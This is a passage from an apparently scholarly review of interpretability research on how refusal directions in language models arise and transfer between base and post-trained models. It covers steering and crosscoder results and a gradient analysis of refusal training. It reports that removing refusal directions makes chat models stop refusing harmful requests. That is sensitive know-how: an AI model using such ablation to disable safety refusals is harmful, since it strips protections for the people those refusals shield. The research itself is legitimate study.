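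In base Llama 3.1, adding the model's own refusal direction produced refusals, but removing it changed the score only from 0.21 to 0.17, a difference of four prompts out of 100. The refusals that the base model gives by default don't seem to depend on the direction that the standard method finds. LLaMA 1 showed the same pattern, while Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 did not.

### The two models that both studies used

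Du and colleagues also tested forward transfer in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the models in which Kissane and colleagues had found the strongest evidence for reuse.

| Chat model | Direction | Harmless requests, direction added | Harmful requests, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | None | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Base | 0.27 | 0.13 |
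| Gemma 2 9B IT | None | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | Chat | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | Base | 0.09 | 0.87 |

In Qwen's chat model, removing the base model's refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 0.85 to 0.13, close to what the chat model's own direction achieved. Du and colleagues conclude that neither the Qwen nor the Gemma base direction can successfully change the chat model's behavior, but that is a fair reading only of the Gemma results.

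The native directions differ in strength, so it helps to express each transfer as a share of the native effect. If $S_0$ is the score without intervention, $S_{\text{own}}$ the score with the model's own direction and $S_{\text{base}}$ the score with the base direction, the share is

$$T = \frac{S_{\text{base}} - S_0}{S_{\text{own}} - S_0}$$

A value of 1 means that the base direction works as well as the native one, and 0 means that it does nothing. Applied to the published scores, the formula gives:

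| Trained model | Share transferred, addition | Share transferred, removal |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 85% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8% | 3% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 37% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 10% | 11% |

The results for Llama 3.1 Instruct and Gemma 2 support the claim that forward transfer fails, but the SFT model's results contradict it for addition and Qwen's contradict it for removal. The shares are rough because each score uses 100 prompts, and the SFT model's 0% is based on a small native effect. Still, sampling error can't explain the shares of 85% and 89%.

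### Low similarity in models trained on matched data

More than one study has found low similarity between the refusal directions of base and post-trained models. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.155 between them in OLMo 3 7B, with a 95% interval from 0.147 to 0.162. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained their own models from pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, so they knew how each had been trained after pretraining. They used ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that reason about safety before answering, and ORPO, a preference method that trains on preferred and rejected responses in one step. In all three families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's direction and from those of the other two methods. The SFT and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than to the direction from SFT on reasoning responses.

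Noise in the prompts doesn't explain these differences. When the researchers resampled the prompts and recomputed the directions, the cosine similarities between the new directions were mostly above 0.9, but between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3 models. The training data were not perfectly matched, because ORPO needs pairs of responses and so used a different, smaller dataset. The results support the finding of low similarity, but the researchers steered each trained model only with its own directions, so they didn't test whether directions transfer between models.

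### The contrast with truthfulness

The same transfer procedure worked well for truth. Du and colleagues computed a direction from true and false statements in each of the three Llama models and found that the three directions had high cosine similarity. A probe built from the base model's direction classified the SFT model's activations for statements about cities with 85.3% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the SFT model's own probe. On the Instruct model, the figures were 95.9% and 94.7%. Across six datasets, the base probe's accuracy was always within four percentage points of that of the target model's own probe. In Mistral 7B, steering with the base direction changed the Instruct model's answers almost exactly as much as steering with the Instruct model's own direction.

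They write that truthfulness probes can transfer either way, but their tables report only forward transfer. Backward transfer is still likely, since cosine similarity is symmetric and the directions are nearly parallel.

The contrast shows that the low cosine for refusal was not an inevitable result of comparing two models. But the truthfulness test was easier to pass. All three Llama models read the same plain statements with no chat template, and every truth direction came from layer 12 and the last token. For refusal, each model had its own prompt format and token position. A base model can also answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" after four examples, so the truth direction can already affect the answer in both base and post-trained models, whereas base Llama 3.1 seldom refuses anything.

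### Why projections and cosines can disagree

Arditi and colleagues compared base activations with the trained direction, while Du and colleagues compared the base direction with the trained direction. The two measurements are related by simple geometry. Let $r_B$ and $r_T$ be the differences in means of the base and trained models at the same layer and token, and let $c$ be the cosine between them. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, the base model's harmful and harmless prompts are then $\lVert r_B\rVert\,c$ apart on average along the trained direction. The interventions follow the same geometry:

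- Adding $r_B$ to the trained model moves its activations the same distance, $\lVert r_B\rVert\,c$, along the trained direction.
- After removal of the base direction from the trained model, the gap along the trained direction is $\lVert r_T\rVert\,(1-c^2)$.

Take a cosine of 0.155, as in OLMo 3, and suppose both vectors have length 10. The base model's two sets of prompts are then 1.55 apart along the trained direction. If individual prompts vary along it with a standard deviation of 0.4, that is nearly 4 standard deviations, and the AUC is

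$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.55/0.4}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 0.997$$

A projection test would show almost perfect separation even though the directions are nearly perpendicular. This assumes a small standard deviation, which is plausible. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo 3 Instruct is among the directions in which activations vary least, while the corresponding direction in the base model is not.

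Adding the base direction moves activations 1.55 along the trained direction, about 15% of the distance that the native direction covers. Removing the base direction has a much smaller effect, leaving $1 - 0.155^2 \approx 98\%$ of the trained model's gap. The near failure of forward removal therefore follows almost arithmetically from the low cosine, so the low similarity and the score of 0.95 after removal are roughly one finding rather than two separate ones. The calculation covers a single layer, whereas the experiments remove the direction at every layer, so it gives only a rough expectation.

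Geometry also limits how far the two groups' results can be reconciled. Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction was expressed similarly in base and chat models, which implies that the gaps along it were roughly the same size. At a single layer and token, the trained model's gap along its own direction is $\lVert r_T\rVert$ and the base model's is $\lVert r_B\rVert\,c$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between $r_B$ and $r_T$. If $c$ were 0.155, the gaps would match only if $r_B$ were about 6.5 times as long as $r_T$. That seems unlikely, so the base and chat directions were probably more similar in their four models than in Llama 3.1 or OLMo 3, at least at the tokens they examined.

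The 0.85 in the SFT model is puzzling for the opposite reason. The base direction barely overlaps with the SFT direction, so adding it should hardly move activations along the SFT direction, yet it produced refusals. Unless almost any added vector has that effect, the base direction must cause refusal in some other way. Later layers might, for instance, convert a harm signal at layer 11 into refusal. A cosine at one layer can't detect this, because it measures only how similar the two directions are, not how they affect later layers.

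### Tokens, layers and strength

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the directions were measured. All three Llama directions came from layer 11, but the base model's was taken at the fourth token from the end of the prompt, the SFT model's at the second from the end and the Instruct model's at the last. In the base model's prompt, only a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon follow the request, so the fourth token from the end should fall at or very near the end of the request.

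Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harm at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last template token. Within a single model, Llama 2 7B Chat, directions from those two positions had an average cosine of about 0.1. Du and colleagues may have compared a harmfulness direction in the base model with a refusal direction in the Instruct model. If so, the cosine would be low even if post-training had changed nothing.

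If so, this would also explain why forward addition has a weak effect. Zhao and colleagues report that steering with a harmfulness direction doesn't always cause refusal. They speculate that models infer refusal from harm, but that the harm signal alone is sometimes not enough. Steering also worked better at some layers than others, and worked best at layer 9 in Llama 2 and layer 13 in Qwen2. A base direction that fails at layer 11 might therefore work better at another layer.

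Position can't fully explain poor transfer. Du and colleagues took the base and chat directions from the same layer and the last token in both Qwen and Gemma, yet Gemma's base direction transferred poorly. Differences between the prompts may also matter. Base Qwen works with its chat version's template, while base Gemma needed an edited one and base Llama 3.1 needed a plain transcript. Qwen, whose two prompts match most closely, also shows the best forward removal. But this is only one small model, and its pretraining data may have contained instruction examples, which would produce the same result.

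The selection step also favors the native direction. Each direction was selected from many candidates for its effect in its own model, so only the native direction is tuned to the model being tested. A fairer test would also select the base model's direction by its effect in the trained model, using prompts held out from the final test. Length matters for the same reason, since a base direction that points the right way but is too short would fail if used at its natural length, as Du and colleagues did.

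The studies also score refusal differently. Du and colleagues' list of opening phrases includes "I don't" and "I am not", so a steered base model that answers "I don't know how to do that" counts as refusing. Such answers may account for some of the 59% refusal score in base Llama 3.1, since LLaMA 1's base direction produced incompetent refusals. Arditi and colleagues used a shorter list but counted a phrase anywhere in the response.

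### The asymmetry, model by model

The usual summary is that refusal directions transfer backward, from post-trained to base models, but not forward. No single study tested both claims on the same models. Du and colleagues report this asymmetry, but for refusal they rely on Kissane and colleagues for the evidence of backward transfer. The table combines the two sets of experiments.

| Base and trained model | Trained direction added to base | Trained direction removed from base | Base direction added to trained | Base direction removed from trained |
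|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Chat | Refusals rise | Refusals nearly vanish | Partial effect | Strong effect |
| Gemma 2 9B, IT | Refusals rise | Refusals nearly vanish | Weak effect | Weak effect |
| LLaMA 1 7B, Vicuna | Refusals rise | No clear effect | Not stated | No effect |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu SFT | Not tested | Not tested | Strong effect | No effect |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | Not tested | Not tested | Weak effect | Weak effect |

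Only Gemma shows the full asymmetry. Its pattern matches the two-dimensional example, in which the base model responds to a refusal component that harmful prompts rarely produce in that model.

This also explains why backward addition is the easiest of the four tests to pass. It requires only that the base model's later layers turn the vector into refusals. Any model trained on many refusals has learned to continue a refusal once something triggers it, much as five words of apology at the start of a reply kept base Llama 2 from giving harmful answers. The test doesn't show that a harmful request would produce the vector in the base model.

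Removal from the base model comes closer to showing that, because it can succeed only if the model's own refusals depend on the direction. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct without its direction still repeated a refusal sentence when a user asked for it, which suggests that removal does more than block stock phrases such as "I cannot". If that also holds in base models, removal in Qwen and Gemma changed whether the models refuse rather than which phrases they can produce.

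### How far each claim reaches

Arditi and colleagues show that, in four base models, a direction taken from the corresponding chat model separates harmful from harmless requests. They also claim that safety training repurposes this direction for refusal, but their base-model data don't establish that.

Kissane and colleagues can claim more for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, where the trained direction causes refusals in the base model and appears necessary for them. They also conclude that chat training reinforces the existing mechanism, a claim about the trained model as well, so the forward tests matter here. In those tests, Qwen's chat version still depends heavily on the base model's direction, but Gemma's mostly does not. Gemma's training either did more than strengthen the existing mechanism or moved it to a direction that the method used on the base model misses.

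The results from Du and colleagues support the claim that the standard method, applied to a base model, often yields a direction with little control over the post-trained model. This matters to anyone hoping to find refusal by studying the base model alone. But post-training may not have built the post-trained model's direction from nothing, because the base model may respond to that direction without producing it. The evidence against reuse is strongest for Llama 3.1, where someone still needs to test the Instruct model's direction by adding it to the base model. If the base model then refused harmless requests at a steering strength where random vectors don't have the same effect, Llama 3.1 would resemble Gemma. If it didn't, the case that post-training created the mechanism would be much stronger.

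## Features shared by base and chat models, and features found only after training

A refusal direction computed as a difference in means combines everything that separates two sets of prompts. A low cosine similarity between the base and chat models' refusal directions can therefore mean that post-training changed every component slightly, or that it left most of them unchanged and added a new one. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders split activations into thousands of separate features, so researchers can check whether the base model also has each one. In Gemma 2 2B, the base and chat models share most features, but several refusal features are almost exclusive to the chat model.

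### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations at one layer. It computes how active each feature $j$ is in an activation $h$, then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' vectors $d_j$:

$$f_j(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j\cdot h + b_j), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j f_j(h)\,d_j + b$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so a feature is inactive unless the activation points far enough along $e_j$. Training minimizes

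$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j(h)\,\lVert d_j\rVert$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active feature. Without it, a dictionary with far more vectors than the activation has dimensions could reconstruct the activation in countless ways, and no single feature would mean much. Training with the penalty typically leaves around a hundred features active at once. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

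### Base-model dictionaries in chat models

If fine-tuning barely changes a model's features, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model should also work on the chat model. Kissane and colleagues tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), before they studied refusal. They trained one autoencoder on the middle layer of Mistral 7B and another on the same layer of Mistral 7B Instruct, each with about 131,000 features. They replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

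| Autoencoder trained on | Tested on | Active features | Rise in prediction loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 98.7% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 96.8% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 98.9% | 60.9% |

The "loss recovered" column makes every autoencoder look good because it compares the rebuilt activations with activations set to zero. Zeroing them gives a loss of 10.37, or $\ln 32{,}000$, which is what a model would get by guessing evenly among Mistral's 32,000 tokens. Even a poor reconstruction therefore recovers most of the gap, and Kissane and colleagues concede in the same post that this baseline is very unrealistic. The other columns still support transfer from base to chat, although the base autoencoder needs 25% more active features and explains 8 points less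 of the variance. Transfer from chat to base is clearly worse.

The two autoencoders also performed similarly on about 50 Alpaca instructions and the chat model's answers. On the answers, the base autoencoder explained 49.7% of the variance and the chat autoencoder 54.4%. But both raised the prediction loss on the answers from 0.16 to almost 0.5, so neither autoencoder reconstructs them well.

The transfer fails in two cases:

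- **Activations of unusual length.** These make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the token that opens a text and at line breaks. The table leaves them out. With them included, the base autoencoder explained only 32.2% of the chat model's variance. Fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens, against 800 million for training from scratch, raised this to 65.4%.
- **The first Gemma 2B.** Its base autoencoder did not work on the chat model, whose weights differ unusually far from the base model's. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* also reports a marked loss of quality for Gemma 2B and good transfer for Mistral 7B, although some individual Gemma features seemed to survive.

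Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder captures refusal. An autoencoder can explain 61% of the variance and still miss a component that varies little, and Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo 3 Instruct is among the directions that vary least. The Alpaca instructions were also ordinary requests that gave a model little reason to refuse. Kissane and colleagues ended by asking why chat models refuse and base models don't, if their activations are so similar, but later that year they found that base models refuse too.

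### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a more direct comparison. A crosscoder runs the same text through both models and computes one activity level per feature from the two activations together. Each feature then has two vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

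The penalty becomes $\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$. If only the chat model uses a feature, its base vector is no help in rebuilding anything and training shrinks it towards zero. The relative length of the two vectors therefore measures where a feature belongs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

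The value is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0 for a feature found only in the base model, and 0.5 for a feature equally strong in both.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups. About 99% were shared, and between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model. For nearly all shared features, the base model's vector and the fine-tuned model's vector pointed the same way. For a few thousand, the match was very poor or even negative, and the researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features and describe the results as preliminary.

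Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), using a dictionary of 16,384 features. They counted about 225 chat-specific features (1.4%) and about 60 base-specific ones (0.4%). One base-specific feature seemed to activate when an assistant starts to answer an instruction, and one chat-specific feature activated at the end of an instruction. They examined only a handful of features and reported none for refusal.

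### Why early crosscoders overcounted chat-only features

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that a crosscoder's L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it too.

One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a component of length 4 to the chat model's activation and one of length 2 to the base model's. If the crosscoder rebuilds a component of true length $c$ with length $z$, the relevant part of the loss is

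$$(c-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is smallest at $z = c - \lambda/2$, or at 0 if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 4$, the chat component shrinks to 2 and the base component vanishes. The true value of $\Delta$ is 0.75, but the crosscoder gives 1 and the feature counts as chat-only.

This error is especially troublesome for refusal. A base model that sometimes refuses should have weak versions of the chat model's refusal features, and the penalty removes weak features first. A feature that post-training only strengthened would then look as if post-training had created it.

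The other cause, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, is that the crosscoder can split one shared feature into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active together. Suppose a shared feature has activity 3 and a vector of length 1 in each model. Its sparsity penalty, in units of $\lambda$, is $3\times(1+1) = 6$. The split pair has the same penalty, $3\times1 + 3\times1 = 6$, and gives the same reconstruction, so training does not favor the shared version.

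To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues asked how well a feature's chat vector explains the base model's activations. They found the multiple $\beta$ that fits best,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 that it has the feature just as strongly. The same fit can locate the error. A shrunken feature turns up in what the crosscoder failed to rebuild of the base activation, and a split feature turns up in what it did rebuild.

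They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the most active features, a fixed average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful base vector to zero, and a split feature wastes capacity by taking two of the 100 places. They trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 features each. They counted a feature as chat-only if $\Delta$ was at least 0.9, base-only if it was at most 0.1, and shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6.

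| | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 (72.7%) | 62,373 (84.6%) |
| Chat-only | 3,176 (4.3%) | 134 (0.2%) |
| Base-only | 1,437 (1.9%) | 5 (under 0.1%) |
| Chat-only features also present in the base model | 2,132 of 3,176 (67.1%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |

Changing the sparsity rule thus cuts the share of chat-only features by a factor of more than 20 for the same two models and layer. The criterion in the last row is a ratio above 0.6. The error was also large in Llama 3.1 8B, where 49.5% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features were false, compared with 13.4% for BatchTopK.

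BatchTopK has its own bias, which favours shared features. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget. This produced more chat-only features, but many of the additional ones were split features, and the number of genuine chat-only features did not rise.

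The total also depends on the cutoff. Of the BatchTopK features, 301 have a ratio below 0.2 and 2,035 have a ratio below 0.6. Many features are partly chat-specific, and the 134 are the most chat-specific.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be hard to interpret because they are active on a large share of tokens and respond to several unrelated things. Minder and colleagues also found that these features tended to be active often in both of their crosscoders, although the chat-only features from BatchTopK were much easier to interpret.

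### Refusal features in the chat-only class

Minder and colleagues describe five refusal-related features among the 134:

| Feature | Active when |
|---|---|
| 70149 | The user asks for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb |
| 24613 | The user's message contains harmful content |
| 7736 | The message touches on sensitive subjects of many kinds |
| 20384 | The message contains stereotypes, as in "Why are men so evil?" |
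| 38009 | The model has just refused |

The bomb question does not activate the stereotype feature. A difference in means over a mixed set of harmful prompts would blend these features, and the blend would change with the prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* similarly found that directions from different categories differ.

Two of the features, added separately to the chat model's activations, changed how it answered "How do I make cheese?" With feature 70149, it replied that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home" and mentioned safety precautions. With feature 20384, added at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then gave some information about cheese. This test used one harmless prompt and only the chat model, so it doesn't show how often the features cause refusal or whether they would affect the base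 model.

In a broader test of whether chat-only features affect behavior, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model with the base model's activations inserted at layer 13. They then added groups of features back and measured how much this closed the gap between the model's predictions and those of the normal chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of the response, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Using all the features closed 78% over those tokens but only 59% over whole responses, so much of the difference between the two models lies outside the dictionary. The conversations were general, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap in refusal these features would close.

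Researchers have left the features shared by the base and chat models largely unexplored, which is partly why all the refusal features they have named in Gemma 2 2B are chat-only.

### New features or old ones in new places

A chat-only label is weaker evidence of a new representation than it appears, because the crosscoder gives each feature one activity level shared by both models. For example, the base model might have a refusal direction that is active when a forum moderator turns someone away, and post-training might make the same direction active when a user makes a request. For that request, only the chat model's activation contains the direction, so the crosscoder can learn a chat-only feature for it. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish this case from a new feature.

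The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose vectors had a cosine above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, which suggests that the models encode some concepts in the same way but use them on different text. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature had a cosine above 0.9 with any feature that was shared or stronger in the base model. This is the best evidence that its refusal features are new directions, but the check would have missed a base feature with a cosine of 0.7.

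The chat template may also make some features look chat-only. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only features are active mainly on the template's special tokens, as is feature 38009, with 97% of its activity there. Base Gemma 2 9B handles this template poorly, so base Gemma 2 2B may have refusal features that activate on a plain "User" and "Assistant" transcript but not on the template. Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder on plain transcripts for this reason. By the same cutoffs, 265 of its features (1.6%) are chat-only, compared with 4.3% for the L1 crosscoder trained with the template. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may explain the difference.

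A feature can also be wrongly classed as shared when post-training has changed its direction, because $\Delta$ compares only the lengths of its base-model and chat-model vectors. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared features had vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Post-training may have changed the direction of the rest.

Base and chat Gemma 2 2B share most of the dictionary. Since probes can read harmfulness from other base models, shared features probably carry much of the information about harm. At the middle layer, the base model hardly produces the features that react to a harmful request in a chat. Its later layers might still turn these features into a refusal if they were added. This happened with the chat model's single direction in the larger Gemma 2 9B, but nobody seems to have added the five features to base Gemma 2 2B. If adding them caused refusals, post-training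 would have taught the model to produce the features in response to harmful requests, but the refusal response to them would predate safety training.

### Following features through training

Comparing only the first and last models can't show which training stage added a feature. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an autoencoder trained before the model is fine-tuned, then fine-tune its dictionary, which lets researchers track how each feature changes. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to a series of pretraining checkpoints to follow how features emerge.

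Minder and colleagues also compared two post-trained models, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason and a version of it that Nvidia had trained further with reinforcement learning. They found 59 features exclusive to the later model with the L1 crosscoder, 58 of them false, and none with BatchTopK. A stage of training can therefore change a model without adding any feature that passes the strict cutoff, although this comparison concerned reasoning and its dictionaries may have missed small changes.

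The same method could be extended to refusal in the open pipelines, since a crosscoder can take any number of models. A crosscoder trained on a base model and its SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints would give each feature four vectors, one per model. A refusal feature whose vectors had lengths of 0, 1, 1 and 1 would have entered during SFT, while one with lengths of 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 1 would have grown from something already in the base model. An L1 penalty would be most likely to erase the second pattern, so the experiment would need BatchTopK or a similar rule. It would also need a prompt format that the base model can follow.

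## What supervised refusal training adds to a base model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage at which developers deliberately teach a model to refuse, and it can work with few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when refusals make up about 5% of the training data, that is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. A model is unlikely to learn what harm is from so few examples, which suggests that SFT attaches a new response to something the base model already represents. The mathematics of a single training step indicates how.

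### The push from a refusal's first word

During SFT the model reads a harmful request and predicts the first word of the response. The loss is high if it gave little probability to the word in the training example. Labunets derived what this loss does to the last layer's activation $h$. Leaving aside a constant offset, the model gives token $k$ a probability $p_k$ proportional to $\exp(w_k\cdot h)$, where $w_k$ is the token's column in the output matrix $W$. If the refusal starts with token $r$, the loss on that token is

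$$\ell = -\log p_r = -\,w_r\cdot h + \log\sum_j \exp(w_j\cdot h)$$

and its gradient with respect to the activation is

$$\nabla_h\,\ell = -\,w_r + \sum_j p_j\,w_j = Wp - w_r$$

Training lowers the loss by pushing $h$ along $w_r - Wp$, towards the vector for the refusal's first word and away from the probability-weighted average of the vectors for the words the model currently expects.

An example with an invented three-word vocabulary shows how similar these pushes can be. In it, "I" has the vector (1, 0), "Sure" has (−1, 0) and "This" has (0, 1), and both refusals in the training data start with "I".

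| Prompt | Probabilities of "I", "Sure", "This" | $Wp$ | Push towards "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | (−0.5, 0.3) | (1.5, −0.3) |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | (−0.1, 0.5) | (1.1, −0.5) |

The model predicts different words after the two prompts, but the two pushes have a cosine of 0.97 because both contain the vector for "I". If the refusal to prompt B started with "This", its push would be (0.1, 0.5), perpendicular to the push for prompt A.

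The push also shrinks as the model learns. Once the model gives "I" a probability close to 1, $Wp$ is close to $w_r$ and the push is almost zero. The push is therefore largest for a base model that seldom starts a reply with a refusal, and very small for a finished instruct model.

Answers to ordinary instructions in the same training data begin in many ways, so training on them pushes activations in many directions. If activations for harmful prompts all move one way and those for harmless prompts don't, the difference between their mean activations should grow in that direction. Labunets conjectures that refusal directions arise this way. The derivation covers only the first token of the response.

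### Stable rank

To measure how far a set of pushes shares one direction, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix $M$ and computes its stable rank:

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values in descending order. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries, and the denominator is the part of that sum along the best-fitting direction. The stable rank is 1 if every row lies on one line and 4 if the rows spread evenly over four perpendicular directions.

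The calculation is simple for the training targets themselves. Let $E$ have one row per refusal, with a 1 in the column of its first token and 0 elsewhere. Different columns are perpendicular, so the squared singular values are just the number of times each first token occurs. For $N$ refusals,

$$\operatorname{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\text{count of the most common first token}}$$

If 80 refusals all start with "I", the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If they use four openings 20 times each, it is 80/20 = 4. Rare openings barely raise the stable rank. If 60 refusals start with "I" and the other 20 each have a unique opening, there are 21 openings, but the stable rank is only 80/60 ≈ 1.3.

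The gradients at the last layer also depend on the model's predictions. They form the matrix $(P-E)W^\top$, where each row of $P$ holds the predicted token probabilities for one prompt, the matching row of $E$ marks the target token, and $W$ holds the output vectors. Varied openings raise this matrix's stable rank only if the predictions and output vectors don't cancel the variety.

### Tests on OLMo 2 1B Instruct

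Labunets tested this account on the instruct model, using seven sets of prompts drawn from AdvBench, WildJailbreak (a dataset of harmful requests and jailbreaks) and XSTest. For each prompt, Labunets took one very small training step on the first token of a response, recorded how the activation changed, and restored the weights. The response was the model's own refusal, the model's answer with its refusal direction removed, or random English words.

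Training steps on refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps on the other two kinds of response moved them against it. The effect was clearest at layer 7, where removing the direction also works well. For 60 prompts, the activation changes and the harmful prompts' displacements from the harmless average had similar stable ranks, around 1 to 3. At layer 7, the main axis of the changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. This is far above chance in 2,048 dimensions, but about two thirds of the axis's squared length lies outside the refusal direction.

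These measurements come from the trained model rather than from the step that turns the base model into the SFT model, so they are limited evidence about the origins of refusal. A model that already refuses gives "I" a high probability after a harmful prompt, so $Wp$ is close to the vector for "I". A gradient step on any other word then pushes the last layer away from "I". The opposite sign for random words in that layer therefore follows almost entirely from the algebra.

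The alignment at layer 7 is more informative, but it has a similar weakness. Because the refusal direction in this model controls whether a refusal begins, a training step that makes refusal more likely would probably move activations along that direction whether SFT or pretraining created it. A better test would be to take the same small training steps on base OLMo 2 1B and compare the resulting activation changes with the difference between the base and SFT models' activations.

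Three further experiments varied the openings:

- **Different refusals for the same prompts.** Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals from a pool of 1 to 16 openings and left the model's weights unchanged. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings. It was about 2.3 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, the last.
- **Different prompts for an unchanged model.** Groups of 80 prompts whose written refusals in the dataset opened more variously also had activations with a higher stable rank. Removing a single direction then lowered refusal slightly less.
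- **Further training.** Labunets fine-tuned copies of the instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings equally often. At the first checkpoint where a copy refused at least 60% of the questions, more openings went with a higher stable rank and a smaller effect from removing one direction.

The second experiment is the weakest because the model never trained on the dataset's refusals during the experiment, so they cannot have affected it. The prompts with more varied refusals may simply have covered more subjects.

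The third experiment supports a causal claim because only the refusals differed between the copies. The largest drop in refusal rate from removing a direction during training was 0.55 for copies trained with 8 openings and 0.375 for copies trained with 16. Both effects peaked in a short window and then declined. Because the copies started from an instruct model that already had a refusal direction, the result shows how varied refusals alter an existing mechanism. Whether they would do the same in a base model is still open.

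Repeated openings may not be the only reason the changes are so concentrated. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) started from Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which the paper calls "base", and fine-tuned it separately on safety data, school mathematics, sentence comparison and tool calls. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 89% of the variance in activation changes after safety training (stable rank about 1.1). After mathematics training, one direction still accounted for 68% (stable rank about 1.5), although worked solutions presumably don't all begin with the same word. Chopra measured every token, not just the one before the response, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Labunets's, but they suggest that fine-tuning often changes early-layer activations along only a few directions, whatever the task.

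### What pretraining contributes to the change

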